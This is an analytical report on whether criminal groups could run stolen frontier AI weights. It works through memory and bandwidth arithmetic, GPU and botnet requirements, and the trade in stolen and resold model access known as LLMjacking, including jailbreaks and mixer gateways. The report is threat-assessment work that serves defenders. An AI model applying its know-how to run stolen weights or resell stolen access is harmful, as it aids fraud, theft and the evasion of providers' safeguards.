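# Whether criminal groups could run stolen frontier AI models

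## What it takes to run a model, and which criminals are meant

Large language models are programs that write text and code in answer to a request. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable ones, keep them on servers they control and let customers use them over the internet. If someone uses a model for crime, the company can log their requests, refuse some of them and close the account. A criminal group with a private copy would avoid these controls. Whether the group could use the copy depends on what the copy consists of, how much work it takes to run, and which group has it.

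### Weights, serving and memory

A language model has two parts: a design, called the architecture, and a very long list of numbers that fill it in, called weights or parameters. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them, over an enormous quantity of text, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. A thief would want the finished weights because they hold everything the model has learned, and copying them avoids the cost of training. A 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

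Serving a model, also called inference, means running the trained model to answer requests. The software first splits the request into tokens, which are words or parts of words; three English words make about four tokens. It then passes the tokens through the model's layers, multiplying by the weights at each layer, to produce one new token. The software adds this token to the text and repeats the process for the next one, so a 300-word answer takes about 400 passes through the model.

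Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at once, do this work. A GPU can calculate only as fast as the numbers reach it, so for good speed the weights have to sit in its own fast memory. Software can keep some of them in the computer's ordinary memory and fetch them as needed, but the chip then spends most of its time waiting, which a single user may tolerate but paying customers will not. Memory is therefore a tighter limit than calculating speed. A model of six billion parameters fits on a good gaming card. A frontier-scale model, with about a trillion parameters or more, needs more memory than any single GPU has, so its operator must spread it over one or more GPU nodes, servers in which several GPUs (usually eight) share fast links. Each conversation in progress takes up further memory, because the software stores its intermediate results, the KV cache,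 to avoid reprocessing earlier text.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and sells only access to the model's answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, usually with the code to run them. RAND leaves published models out of its study because guarding one copy achieves nothing once anyone can download another. As with an open-weight model, no company would see the requests sent to a stolen closed model, and this is the similarity that matters most to a criminal. Unlike someone using an open-weight model, the thief would have no published code or instructions, although RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief would avoid the filters that the company runs on its servers, but any habit of refusing that was trained into the weights would remain.

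### Running a model, selling it and developing one

Arguments about criminals and AI often slide between three aims that differ enormously in cost.

The cheapest option is to run a model for a few people. Hughes, Collier and Thomas, researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, did this for their study of cybercrime forums, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026). They sorted 97,895 forum threads with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model of about 20 billion parameters, without any cloud service. The job took four days, or roughly 24,000 threads a day. A criminal crew going through stolen documents would have a similar task. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by Rapid7, a security company that follows underground markets, describes attackers using models to summarise large sets of stolen files and pick out what they can turn into money. This work can wait overnight,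 even with a frontier-scale model, but the hardware must still hold all the model's weights before it can produce an answer.

An operator serving a model to thousands of paying customers needs spare machines, staff who can repair them, and a way to take payment. Requests arrive together and at all hours, each needs its own working memory, and customers leave if the service is slow or down. Criminals do sell chatbots on subscription, some with private support channels, but Rapid7 finds that most of these services rely on somebody else's model, using a wrapper around a commercial service, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its limits), or an open-weight model with some extra training. The sellers know how to run a subscription business, but few have had to run a very large model.

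Developing a frontier model is far beyond either. Hughes and his co-authors write that "essentially no actors in the underground ecosystem" have the capacity, resources or technical knowledge for it. The finding is convincing, but it does not show that criminals would fail to run a stolen model, because they would not have to develop it themselves. Adapting a finished model is also easier than developing one, since lighter methods of retraining work on consumer hardware for models of modest size.

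### The kinds of criminal group

"Criminals" covers people with almost nothing in common except that they break the law, and four kinds of group matter here.

Forum novices, or "skids" in underground slang, use tools that others made and often do not understand them. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the yearly cybercrime assessment by the European Union's police agency, describes forums as their starting point, with tutorials, recruitment and vetting. Hughes and colleagues reproduce an exchange that began in early 2025, when a user posted a guide to disguising malware with code from DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. Another user replied that a threat analyst facing opponents who worked like this could finish a day's work in an hour. Novices have little money or skill, so any model they run themselves will be small.

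Some criminals make their living by selling tools and access to other criminals. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvian nationals who, according to Europol, had run at least 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that hold many phone cards, with 40,000 active cards. Their many customers rented the phone numbers and used them to open more than 49 million online accounts, many for fraud. The case shows that criminals can buy, house and maintain equipment in quantity. But SIM boxes are much cheaper and simpler than GPU nodes, so it doesn't prove that criminals have the skill to run GPU nodes.

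Ransomware groups break into an organisation's network, encrypt or copy its data, and demand payment. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. A brand often works like a franchise, in which a core team maintains the malware and rents it to affiliates who break into networks. LockBit, which the UK's National Crime Agency and its partners disrupted in February 2024, worked this way. Such groups have experienced intruders and, when victims pay, substantial money, but they split it among people who may work for several brands.

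Scam conglomerates have the largest turnover of these groups. The security-industry association ASIS reports Europol's estimate that Black Axe, a network active in online fraud, drug trafficking, kidnapping and many other crimes, takes in billions of euros a year. That would be enough to pay for any hardware, but Europol adds that the money comes from many small operations, so no one in the network necessarily controls the whole sum. The estimate also doesn't show whether Black Axe has the engineers to run a model. Fraud networks do have a use for models at high volume, and some already use voice chatbots to screen victims before a human takes over the call. According to Europol, fraudsters often rely on jailbroken public models.

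Hughes and his colleagues study only underground forums, not serious organised crime or state hackers. So their evidence, though the most systematic on how criminals use these models, applies mainly to novices and sellers of tools. It is weaker for ransomware groups and weaker still for organisations like Black Axe.

### How one group buys what another does well

No group needs to master every skill in this list, because cybercriminals divide the work among themselves. According to Hughes and colleagues, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools and carried out their own attacks in the 1980s and early 1990s. Some of them later sold tools, but these were hard to use, so a market developed for help configuring them. Sellers then found it more profitable to keep the tools, run them themselves and charge for the results. Cybercriminals call this cybercrime-as-a-service.

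Criminals can now buy what they need for a ransomware attack from separate suppliers. One sells stolen logins to company networks, another rents out the malware, and a third provides bulletproof hosting, which means servers whose operator knowingly ignores abuse complaints and police requests. When the ransom arrives, a mixing service blends it with other people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Europol says that one such service, Cryptomixer, handled more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin between 2016 and its closure in November 2025. Shutting down one supplier seldom stops the trade for long. In a report on cybercrime as a threat to national security, Google says it expects other groups offering the same service to quickly replace one that is disrupted.

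A gang with stolen weights and no engineers could look for a specialist to run the model. Criminals can already hire specialists for nearly every other step in a crime, which is the best reason to doubt any argument that rests on the skills of a single gang. But they may not find one for this step. Specialists appear where many buyers want the same thing, and there are few stolen frontier models to run, whereas thousands of criminals want logins. Criminal markets are also poorly suited to long-term arrangements. Europol describes short-lived platforms, widespread mistrust, and administrators who disappear with their users' money. Letting a stranger host the weights would take much more trust than buying a stolen password, because the host could copy and sell them.

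### Stealing weights and running them

Most research on this threat deals with the theft. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity" by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same scale.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors |
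|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable hacker | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal hacker groups; insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
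| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public methods | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

On RAND's scale of attacker capability, forum novices belong at OC1. Many tool sellers fit OC2, and the best ransomware groups reach OC3, which RAND names after cybercrime syndicates and insiders. A scam conglomerate has no obvious place, because the scale rates a single intrusion, not the wealth of whoever ordered it. RAND's experts judged that eight of 38 attack methods were probably feasible only above OC3. Their scores assume a victim with the defences of an average technology company, so they are a poor guide to how criminals would fare against a well-guarded AI laboratory.

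Insiders show most clearly that stealing a model and running it are separate problems. RAND puts them in OC3 because of their access, though they have far less money and expertise than a professional crew. An employee with the right permissions might copy weights that no ransomware gang could reach, but own no machine able to load them. The security vendor TrendAI reports that brokers already recruit corporate insiders with fixed payments and shares of the profit. It expects demand for people inside AI companies to rise, though it sells protection and so has an interest in that forecast. If the forecast is right, the weights could end up with a buyer who had no part in the theft and whose hardware can't be inferred from his OC level.

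RAND briefly discusses what an attacker would need to run stolen weights. It names two prerequisites, computing power for inference and knowledge of the architecture, and calls abuse of the model "eminently feasible" once an attacker has the weights. It estimates that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. That figure spreads the cost of a large machine over all its output, so it fits an operator who already has the machine and keeps it busy. A gang with no machine and too little work to keep one busy would have to pay for the whole installation before producing its first token. The estimate also dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to the cost of running the larger models that a thief would want now.

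State-linked groups are hard to class as either criminals or governments. North Korean hackers steal cryptocurrency, as ordinary thieves do, but they work for a state whose yearly spending on cyber operations RAND, citing outside allegations, puts at $400 million to $800 million. States also hire criminal networks for disruptive attacks, and Europol describes them as "simply another customer" in the criminal service economy. RUSI's *Why Biasing Advanced Persistent Threats over Cybercrime is a Security Risk*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that advanced techniques once reserved for states are now common among criminals. That may well be true of breaking into systems, but it doesn't follow that criminals can also run a frontier-scale model. A state can supply a data centre, salaried engineers and a reason to keep the model secret, while a gang must find all of these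 for itself. Evidence about ransomware crews is therefore a weak guide to what a state-backed group could do.

Once a group without such a sponsor has the weights, whether it runs the model depends on four things. It needs hardware with enough memory to hold the model and enough speed to make it useful. It needs someone willing to sell or rent those GPUs to a customer who prefers not to be identified. It needs the skill, its own or hired, to make many GPUs work together. And it needs a reason to run the model itself instead of selling the weights, demanding a ransom for them, or paying for access to a model someone else runs.

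## How much hardware a frontier-scale model needs

Outsiders can judge the need for hardware better than the other three needs, because most of it is arithmetic. Anyone who knows how many parameters a model has and how many bits its operator uses to store each one can estimate how much memory it takes. This ranges from a few gigabytes, for models that fit on an ordinary gaming computer, to several thousand for the largest closed models, if current guesses about their size are right.

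### The memory formula

Eight bits make a byte, so the memory a model needs is

memory in bytes = (parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8) + KV cache

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB for its weights, plus memory for the conversation. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, reduces the memory for the weights to 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software has to round every weight. To limit the rounding error, it keeps a scaling factor for each small group of weights, which lets the same 16 values represent large numbers in one group and small numbers in another.

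The rounding lowers quality, though often by less than one might expect. Mistral AI, a French developer, offers a 4-bit version of an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, it performs about as well as the 8-bit version, but gets worse when the input is longer than about 64,000 tokens. That might affect a ransomware crew feeding in long stolen documents, but not a fraudster writing short messages. Developers can avoid much of the loss by imitating the rounding during training, so that the weights adjust to it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3, its largest open-weight model. Someone who stole the 16-bit weights of a model trained without this step would have to round them afterwards and accept any loss of quality.

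The table applies the formula to four models and counts only the weights, not the KV cache. Nvidia's H200 data-centre GPU has 141 GB of memory, and a node of eight has 1,128 GB, the figure given in *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer. The parameter count for Mistral Large 4 comes from Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). The closed model is hypothetical.

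| Model | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB | A gaming card with 8 GB, at 4 bits |
| 40 billion parameters | 80 GB | 40 GB | 20 GB | A gaming card with 24 GB, at 4 bits |
| Mistral Large 4, 1.05 trillion parameters | 2,100 GB | 1,050 GB | 525 GB | One node of eight H200s, at 8 bits |
| Closed model, assumed 5 trillion parameters | 10,000 GB | 5,000 GB | 2,500 GB | 36 H200s at 8 bits, or 18 at 4 bits |

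A forum novice with a good gaming computer could load either of the two small models. A tool seller or a ransomware crew could run models between these and the trillion-parameter ones on a single server. Mistral Medium 3.5, for example, has 128 billion parameters and runs on four GPUs, according to heise online's *Mistral AI*, a German news report. An operator needs a machine built for data centres to run Mistral Large 4, and several such machines working together to run the 5-trillion-parameter model.

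### Why real models need more than the formula gives

By the formula, Mistral Large 4 fits on eight H200s at 8 bits with 78 GB to spare. But the files developers publish are somewhat larger than the formula predicts, which matters when the fit is this tight. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, at three precisions, so it is a good check on the formula. The formula gives 550 GB at 4 bits, 1,100 GB at 8 bits and 2,200 GB at 16 bits. According to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, the actual files are 626 GB, 1,170 GB and 2,220 GB, so they are about 14% larger than predicted at 4 bits but 1% larger at 16 bits.

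A compressed model's files are larger than its parameter count implies, mostly because developers choose not to compress some parts. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits, but its files take up about 1.56 TB. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, Moonshot stores most of the weights in 4 bits but keeps the attention layers, which relate each word to the others, and several smaller parts at higher precision. The scaling factors, one for every 32 weights, also take up space.

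If Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits exceeded the formula by as much as Ergo does, it would take about 1,117 GB and leave 11 GB on the whole node. An operator would do better to use fewer bits or newer cards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the quantized version runs on four B200 or B300 GPUs, which belong to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, and have more memory per card. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives similar minimums for Ergo: four GB300 GPUs at 4 bits, eight Blackwell GPUs at 8 bits and 16 at 16 bits. So a trillion-parameter model now needs at least half of one recent node. That is far more than a gaming computer, but it is a single server, which many businesses own.

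Kimi K3 is the largest of the open models here, and published GPU counts for it differ by a factor of eight. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind the widely used open-source inference engine vLLM, says the model "can barely fit" on one node of eight B300s and needs at least 16 of the smaller B200s. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists 32 H200s or 16 GB200s for a single copy. One user got it working on 16 H200s and posted the measurements on Moonshot AI's page for the model. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the general term for such chips.

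Eight B300s are enough to load the model and answer some requests. Moonshot recommends 64 GPUs for companies that want each answer to be cheap, since serving becomes more efficient when fast links join more GPUs, as the cloud company Hyperstack explains. A criminal group with a few users could use fewer GPUs and pay more for each answer.

### How large closed models are

Companies that keep their weights secret usually keep the parameter count secret too, so the public figures come from executives or second-hand estimates. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put OpenAI's best model at about 1.8 trillion parameters. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that his company xAI had based Grok 3 and Grok 4 on a 3-trillion-parameter model, and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. Musk was in a position to know the size of his own company's models, but he also had a reason to advertise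 it.

In *MEDEC*, a test of how well models find mistakes in medical notes, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) listed OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 1.76 trillion parameters and the later GPT-4o at about 200 billion. They warned that most such figures were estimates. Their number for GPT-4 matches Huang's, but similar numbers had circulated as rumours since 2023, so the match may not be independent confirmation. If these estimates are right, GPT-4o is about a ninth the size of GPT-4, which shows that newer models are not always bigger. The 5 trillion parameters in the table are therefore an assumption near the top of the range, and a stolen closed model could be much smaller and much easier to run.

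Outsiders cannot reliably infer a model's size from its price, speed or ability. Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 are open models whose sizes are known. Mistral AI charges $2.10 for a million tokens of output from Mistral Large 4, while Moonshot charges $15 for Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3 costs seven times as much but has less than three times as many parameters. Speed depends on the chips as well as the model. Ergo produces about 400 tokens a second on Amazon's usual chips and 2,200 when Amazon adds a specialised one. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65.4% of tasks in a software-engineering test, against 55.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Although Amazon designed and ran the test itself, the results make it hard to argue that a strong closed model must be much larger than a trillion parameters.

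A thief could resolve this uncertainty by checking the size of the stolen files, so it mainly affects people trying to estimate the threat in advance.

### Memory for conversations

The formula's other term, the KV cache, depends on how many people use the model and how much text each of them gives it. *Mistral Large 3*, a page on ApX's site for calculating hardware requirements, puts the 675-billion-parameter model's cache at 352 KB per token. At that rate, a conversation of about 8,000 tokens takes 2.75 GB, and one that fills the model's 256,000-token limit takes about 88 GB.

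Mistral Large 3 needs about 675 GB at 8 bits, which leaves about 450 GB free on a node of eight H200s. That is enough for about 160 short conversations at once, or five of the longest. At 8 bits, Mistral Large 4 might leave 11 GB free on the same node, which would hold four short conversations if it used as much memory per token as Mistral Large 3. That would be enough for one person but not for someone selling access.

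A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much memory its conversations need, because developers use such different methods to reduce it. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, compresses the cache about tenfold, according to Discoverer. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a cache that grows with the conversation. Even so, in the test on 16 H200s, the memory left after the weights had loaded could hold only 308,608 tokens across all conversations, less than a third of the million tokens that Kimi K3 can accept in one.

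### Mixture-of-experts and the speed ceiling

A computer with enough memory may still be too slow to use, because its memory can deliver only so many bytes of weights a second. This limit, the memory bandwidth, sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second, at most = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

In an ordinary model, every token uses every weight. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model's router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and that the model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion of 1.05 trillion. This design makes a model much faster, but the operator still has to keep every expert in memory, because the router chooses again at each layer and for each new token, and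 any expert may be needed at any moment.

Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion weights for each token, which take up 26 GB at 4 bits per weight. An H200 reads about 4.8 TB a second from its own memory. If several H200s hold the model and take turns, each handling its own layers, they can generate at most about 185 tokens a second (4.8 TB divided by 26 GB). If every token used all the weights, the cards would have to read 525 GB per token and could generate at most about nine tokens a second.

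The same calculation applies to a group with no suitable GPUs. Suppose its workstation has enough ordinary memory to hold Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits and can read 200 GB a second from it. The workstation could generate at most just under eight tokens a second, or a 300-word answer in about 50 seconds, which is slow but usable for one person. However, many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Kimi K3 always does. At eight tokens a second, 5,000 tokens of reasoning take more than ten minutes. The assumed 5-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits would need 5 TB of ordinary memory, and if it also used 5% of its weights for each token, it would generate less than one token a second.

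Actual speeds for one user fall well below the limit set by memory speed. Sixteen H200s can together read about 77 TB a second, and Kimi K3 at 4 bits needs roughly 52 GB per token, so in principle they could produce about 1,500 tokens a second. The user who tested this setup measured 16.8, and attributed the low speed largely to older chips having to convert 4-bit weights into another format before using them. On sixteen GB300s, which handle 4-bit weights directly, the vLLM project measured 118 tokens a second, and 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all at once. A group with older or second-hand GPUs might therefore be able to fit a frontier-scale model in memory but run it many times more slowly than a company would.

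The speed ceiling applies to writing but not to reading a prompt, because the chip can process many of the prompt's tokens together. According to Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a small provider's account of serving the model, how fast the model reads depends mainly on the chip's calculating speed, and how fast it writes depends mainly on memory bandwidth. A ransomware crew sorting stolen files has the model read a lot and write a few words, so the ceiling matters less for the crew than for a chatbot seller, whose customers want long answers.

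### Why many users need more than one

One copy of the model can serve many people at once. Once the chip has fetched a block of weights, it can apply them to many conversations before fetching the next, a practice called batching. Total output then grows much faster than the hardware's workload. In the Kimi K3 test on H200s, going from one request to 54 at once raised total output from 16.8 to about 147 tokens a second, while the typical wait for a 512-token answer rose from 28 seconds to about a minute. Batching helps mixture-of-experts models less than others because different conversations use different experts, so the chip has to fetch more of them.

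One copy of a model can serve only so many users at once, because each conversation takes up KV cache and each user gets a smaller share of the output. If a criminal chatbot had 200 customers waiting for answers at the same moment, and each expected ten tokens a second, it would have to produce 2,000 tokens a second. At the rate in the H200 test, that would take 14 copies of Kimi K3, or 224 GPUs. This overstates the need, because total output in the test was still rising at 54 requests and newer chips are much faster. But even with a tenfold improvement, the operator would need about 22 GPUs to run a business that is small by the standards of commercial chatbots.

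Demand also varies through the day, so an operator who buys enough GPUs for the busiest hour leaves many of them idle at night. Companies with millions of users can even this out by serving several time zones. A criminal group with a few hundred customers would pay for idle machines whether it bought them or rented them by the month.

### Links between GPUs

The formulas treat several GPUs as one large memory. This works only if the GPUs exchange results quickly, and how much they exchange depends on how the operator divides the model among them.

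One way to split a model across cards is to give each card, or group of cards, a run of consecutive layers and pass each token's intermediate results from one to the next. This moves little data, but only one card or group works on a given token at a time, so one user's answer comes no faster than if a single card or group did all the work. The other way is to split every layer across all the cards, which then work on the same token together. This is faster for one user, but the cards have to combine their results at every layer before they can continue. vLLM describes a basic version that does this twice per layer, or about 186 times per token for Kimi K3's 93 layers.

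Within a node, GPUs exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections in a tiny fraction of a second. Data moving between nodes has to cross a network, and even specialised data-centre networks are slower. The vLLM team reports that splitting layers across GPUs gives each user good speed but leaves little room for the cache, which keeps total output low. Spreading the model's experts over many GPUs raises total output, but the network then limits how fast each user gets an answer. Serious operators therefore buy many GPUs joined by fast links, and eight separate computers with one good GPU each are a poor substitute for a node.

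### Pooling scattered computers

Criminals already control botnets, large networks of hijacked computers that have sent spam and flooded websites with traffic for decades. A botnet could in principle supply enough memory to run a frontier-scale model. If Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits takes about 600 GB in practice, and a gaming card with 24 GB can give 20 GB to the weights, then 30 computers with such cards could hold it. Most hijacked machines have much weaker graphics cards or none at all, so a real botnet would have to be far larger.

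The main obstacle is the delay in sending data over the internet. Suppose a message takes 30 milliseconds to travel from one home to another. If the computers split every layer between them, as the cards in a node do, each token needs 186 exchanges, which take more than five seconds, and a 400-token answer takes about 37 minutes. If each computer instead runs its own consecutive layers, each token needs about 30 handovers, which take roughly 0.9 seconds, and the same answer takes about six minutes.

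Six minutes might be acceptable to somebody who runs jobs overnight, especially as the chain can work on other requests while each token travels. Long documents take longer because each computer has to send more data to the next. In Kimi K3, the intermediate result for each token is a list of 7,168 numbers, about 14 KB at 16 bits, so a document of 10,000 tokens produces roughly 140 MB for each computer to send. On a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, each transfer takes almost a minute. For a model of that width, 30 computers would need about half an hour to read the document once, though they could start on another every minute or so. That comes to about 1,500 documents a day, a sixteenth of the number of forum threads that Hughes and his colleagues sorted daily with a much smaller model. The threads may have been shorter, but a criminal who only wants stolen documents sorted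 would probably do better with the small model.

Home computers also switch off without warning. If each of the 30 were available 95% of the time, all 30 would be running at once only about a fifth of the time. The operator could keep spare copies of every part of the model, but that would take two or three times as many machines with good graphics cards, and the operator would have to keep their owners from noticing the noise, the heat and the slow games.

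## Stolen and resold access to other companies' models

Criminals can avoid the hardware problem by using a model on its developer's servers while someone else pays. Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for running models with another customer's credentials or on a hijacked server. The criminal needs only a password or key, regardless of how many GPUs the model requires, and the provider's engineers keep the model running.

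Much of what the public knows about criminal use of strong models concerns models hosted in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Thieves, spies and political activists sent their requests to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, over the internet as any customer would. Some malware can't work without a hosted model. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), an Android backdoor called PROMPTSPY sends a description of the victim's screen to Google's Gemini model, which returns the places to tap. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal chatbot advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

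These sources can't show what share of criminal use takes place on hosted models. Providers can study the requests that reach their own servers, but a gang running an open-weight model on its own computer leaves no such record, so public reports may overstate the hosted share. This bias matters less for closed models such as Claude and GPT, which criminals can use only through somebody's account unless someone has stolen the weights.

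### From a stolen key to a subscription

Companies usually access hosted models through staff accounts or through software that sends an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to bill. The provider can't easily tell who is using the key, so a thief who has it can run the model at the owner's expense.

Criminals find some keys in public code, phone apps or websites, where developers left them by mistake. They steal others with malware on employees' computers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that in the incidents Google investigated in 2026, intruders most often started with a stolen cloud credential. Such a credential can give access to much of a company's cloud account as well as its AI services. In several cases the intruders turned on AI services that the company had turned off, so a company that doesn't use language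 models can still receive a large bill for them. Criminals also look for open endpoints, which are servers where a company runs a model but has forgotten to require a password.

The thief then checks whether the access works and which models it covers. Anthropic found that some groups grade what they have stolen by its resale value.

A reseller collects many working credentials and puts them behind a gateway. This program forwards each customer's request under one of the credentials and returns the answer. Google calls this kind of service an LLM mixer. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, mixers also track each customer's usage and hide where the requests came from. Customers subscribe through messaging services such as Telegram and Discord, and never see the stolen credentials.

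Resellers keep losing their stolen keys and must replace them quickly or lose customers. Victims notice the bill, or providers notice strange traffic, and cancel the keys. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes sellers who promise a free new account if the provider blocks the first one.

This constant need for new keys gives thieves a steady market, and some of them now specialise. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google has begun to see some criminals break into companies while others run the mixers, much as ransomware groups buy stolen logins from other criminals. In one investigation, Google saw two such groups working together.

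Buyers have no good way to check which model they are getting. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but passed its customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. An advertisement for cheap Claude access is therefore weak evidence that its buyers are using Claude.

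### How the trade grew

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, according to *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, an article on the Polish business site Infor.pl. The trade used gateways from the start. In its first report, *LLMjacking*, Sysdig found that an intruder's traffic matched a freely available gateway program, which manages many accounts at once without revealing their credentials.

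Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) describes several motives for stealing access to models. Some attackers wanted free use for themselves, while others sold access to people whom a provider had banned or to customers in sanctioned countries. Sysdig estimated that an attacker could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day, nearly three times its earlier figure. Sysdig sells cloud security, so a high estimate helped its business.

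In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group of unidentified people in a US federal court in Virginia, and two months later it named four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls their network Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, members collected customer credentials that had leaked onto public websites, used them to reach AI services including its own, and sold the access with instructions for producing forbidden content, such as fake intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft divided the network into those who made the tools, those who adapted and supplied them, and those who used them. The buyers in this case mostly wanted to get past content rules, so not all demand for stolen access comes from professional criminals.

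*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) gives the first detailed account of how resellers find open endpoints. The security company Pillar Security set up honeypots, which are decoy servers, to look like unprotected AI systems and recorded who tried to use them. Between December 2025 and January 2026 the company logged 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day. Bots first scanned the internet for open servers. Machines linked to a marketplace then tested the servers, typically two to eight hours after a public scan had listed them. The marketplace sold access to more than 30 providers' models at 40% to 60% below the normal price, accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal, and ran on bulletproof hosting, which tolerates illegal activity. Cohen and Fogel traced it to a person who uses the alias "Hecker", partly because the marketplace's administration page greeted visitors with that name.

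The experiment is good evidence that a business was systematically looking for open AI servers, but weaker evidence of how big that business was. The 35,000 sessions were attempts on decoys, so the total depends on how many decoys Pillar ran, which Pillar did not state in its public summary. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for ways into companies' files and databases, so the reseller accounted for only part of the total.

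The decoys also can't show where the marketplace got the access it sold. An open server usually offers whatever open-weight model its owner has installed, so the marketplace, which lists more than 30 providers, probably also relied heavily on stolen keys or shared accounts. Pillar sells products for finding and protecting exposed AI systems, and its summary ends by advertising them. This gives the company a reason to lead with the largest number, but it is no reason to doubt that the sessions happened.

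### What victims lose and what buyers pay

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, November 2026) gives the most recent figures. Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins, responded to several cases in 2026 at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day at some of these companies, and at some the total reached $1 million before the company cut off the attackers.

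Unlike Sysdig's estimate two years earlier, these figures come from charges to real companies. They probably describe the worst cases, because a firm that loses a few hundred dollars is unlikely to call in Mandiant. They also reflect the provider's normal prices, which can be far higher than what the thieves earned or what the provider spent on running the model. Google sells Mandiant's help, so it gains when companies worry about such bills, but it also sells cloud computing, so it has less reason to advertise break-ins on services like its own. TechRadar goes further than Google did, writing that costs can reach six digits in six minutes. Google's statement, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, refers to large spikes "in a matter of hours".

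One reseller in the Google report, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use and claims to offer the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A criminal supplying Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, and the victim was charged nearly $1 million. Covering that bill would take a month's fees from more than 16,000 subscribers.

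If the 500,000 calls account for the whole bill, each cost about $2, which is a lot for one answer. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, so $2 would buy about 130,000 tokens. Either Jet Night's customers were giving the models long jobs, such as programming work in which the model rereads a large amount of code at every step, or the bill covers more than those eight hours.

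Google concludes from Jet Night's low price that it can make a profit only with stolen keys. That is likely, given the case above, but the price alone doesn't prove it. A reseller can also cut costs by sharing one paid account among many customers or signing up repeatedly for free trials, both of which Google's own researchers described in May, or by secretly substituting a cheaper model, as the fake Claude seller did. Jet Night's outages are better evidence. It has announced several on its Telegram channel, and Google thinks they probably happened because victims discovered the break-ins and cancelled their keys.

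Stolen accounts are also sold individually. Google's researchers found discounts of up to 97% on access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by LB.ua. The companies' best subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, and a $200 subscription would cost $6 at that discount. The largest discount may apply to accounts that stop working within days.

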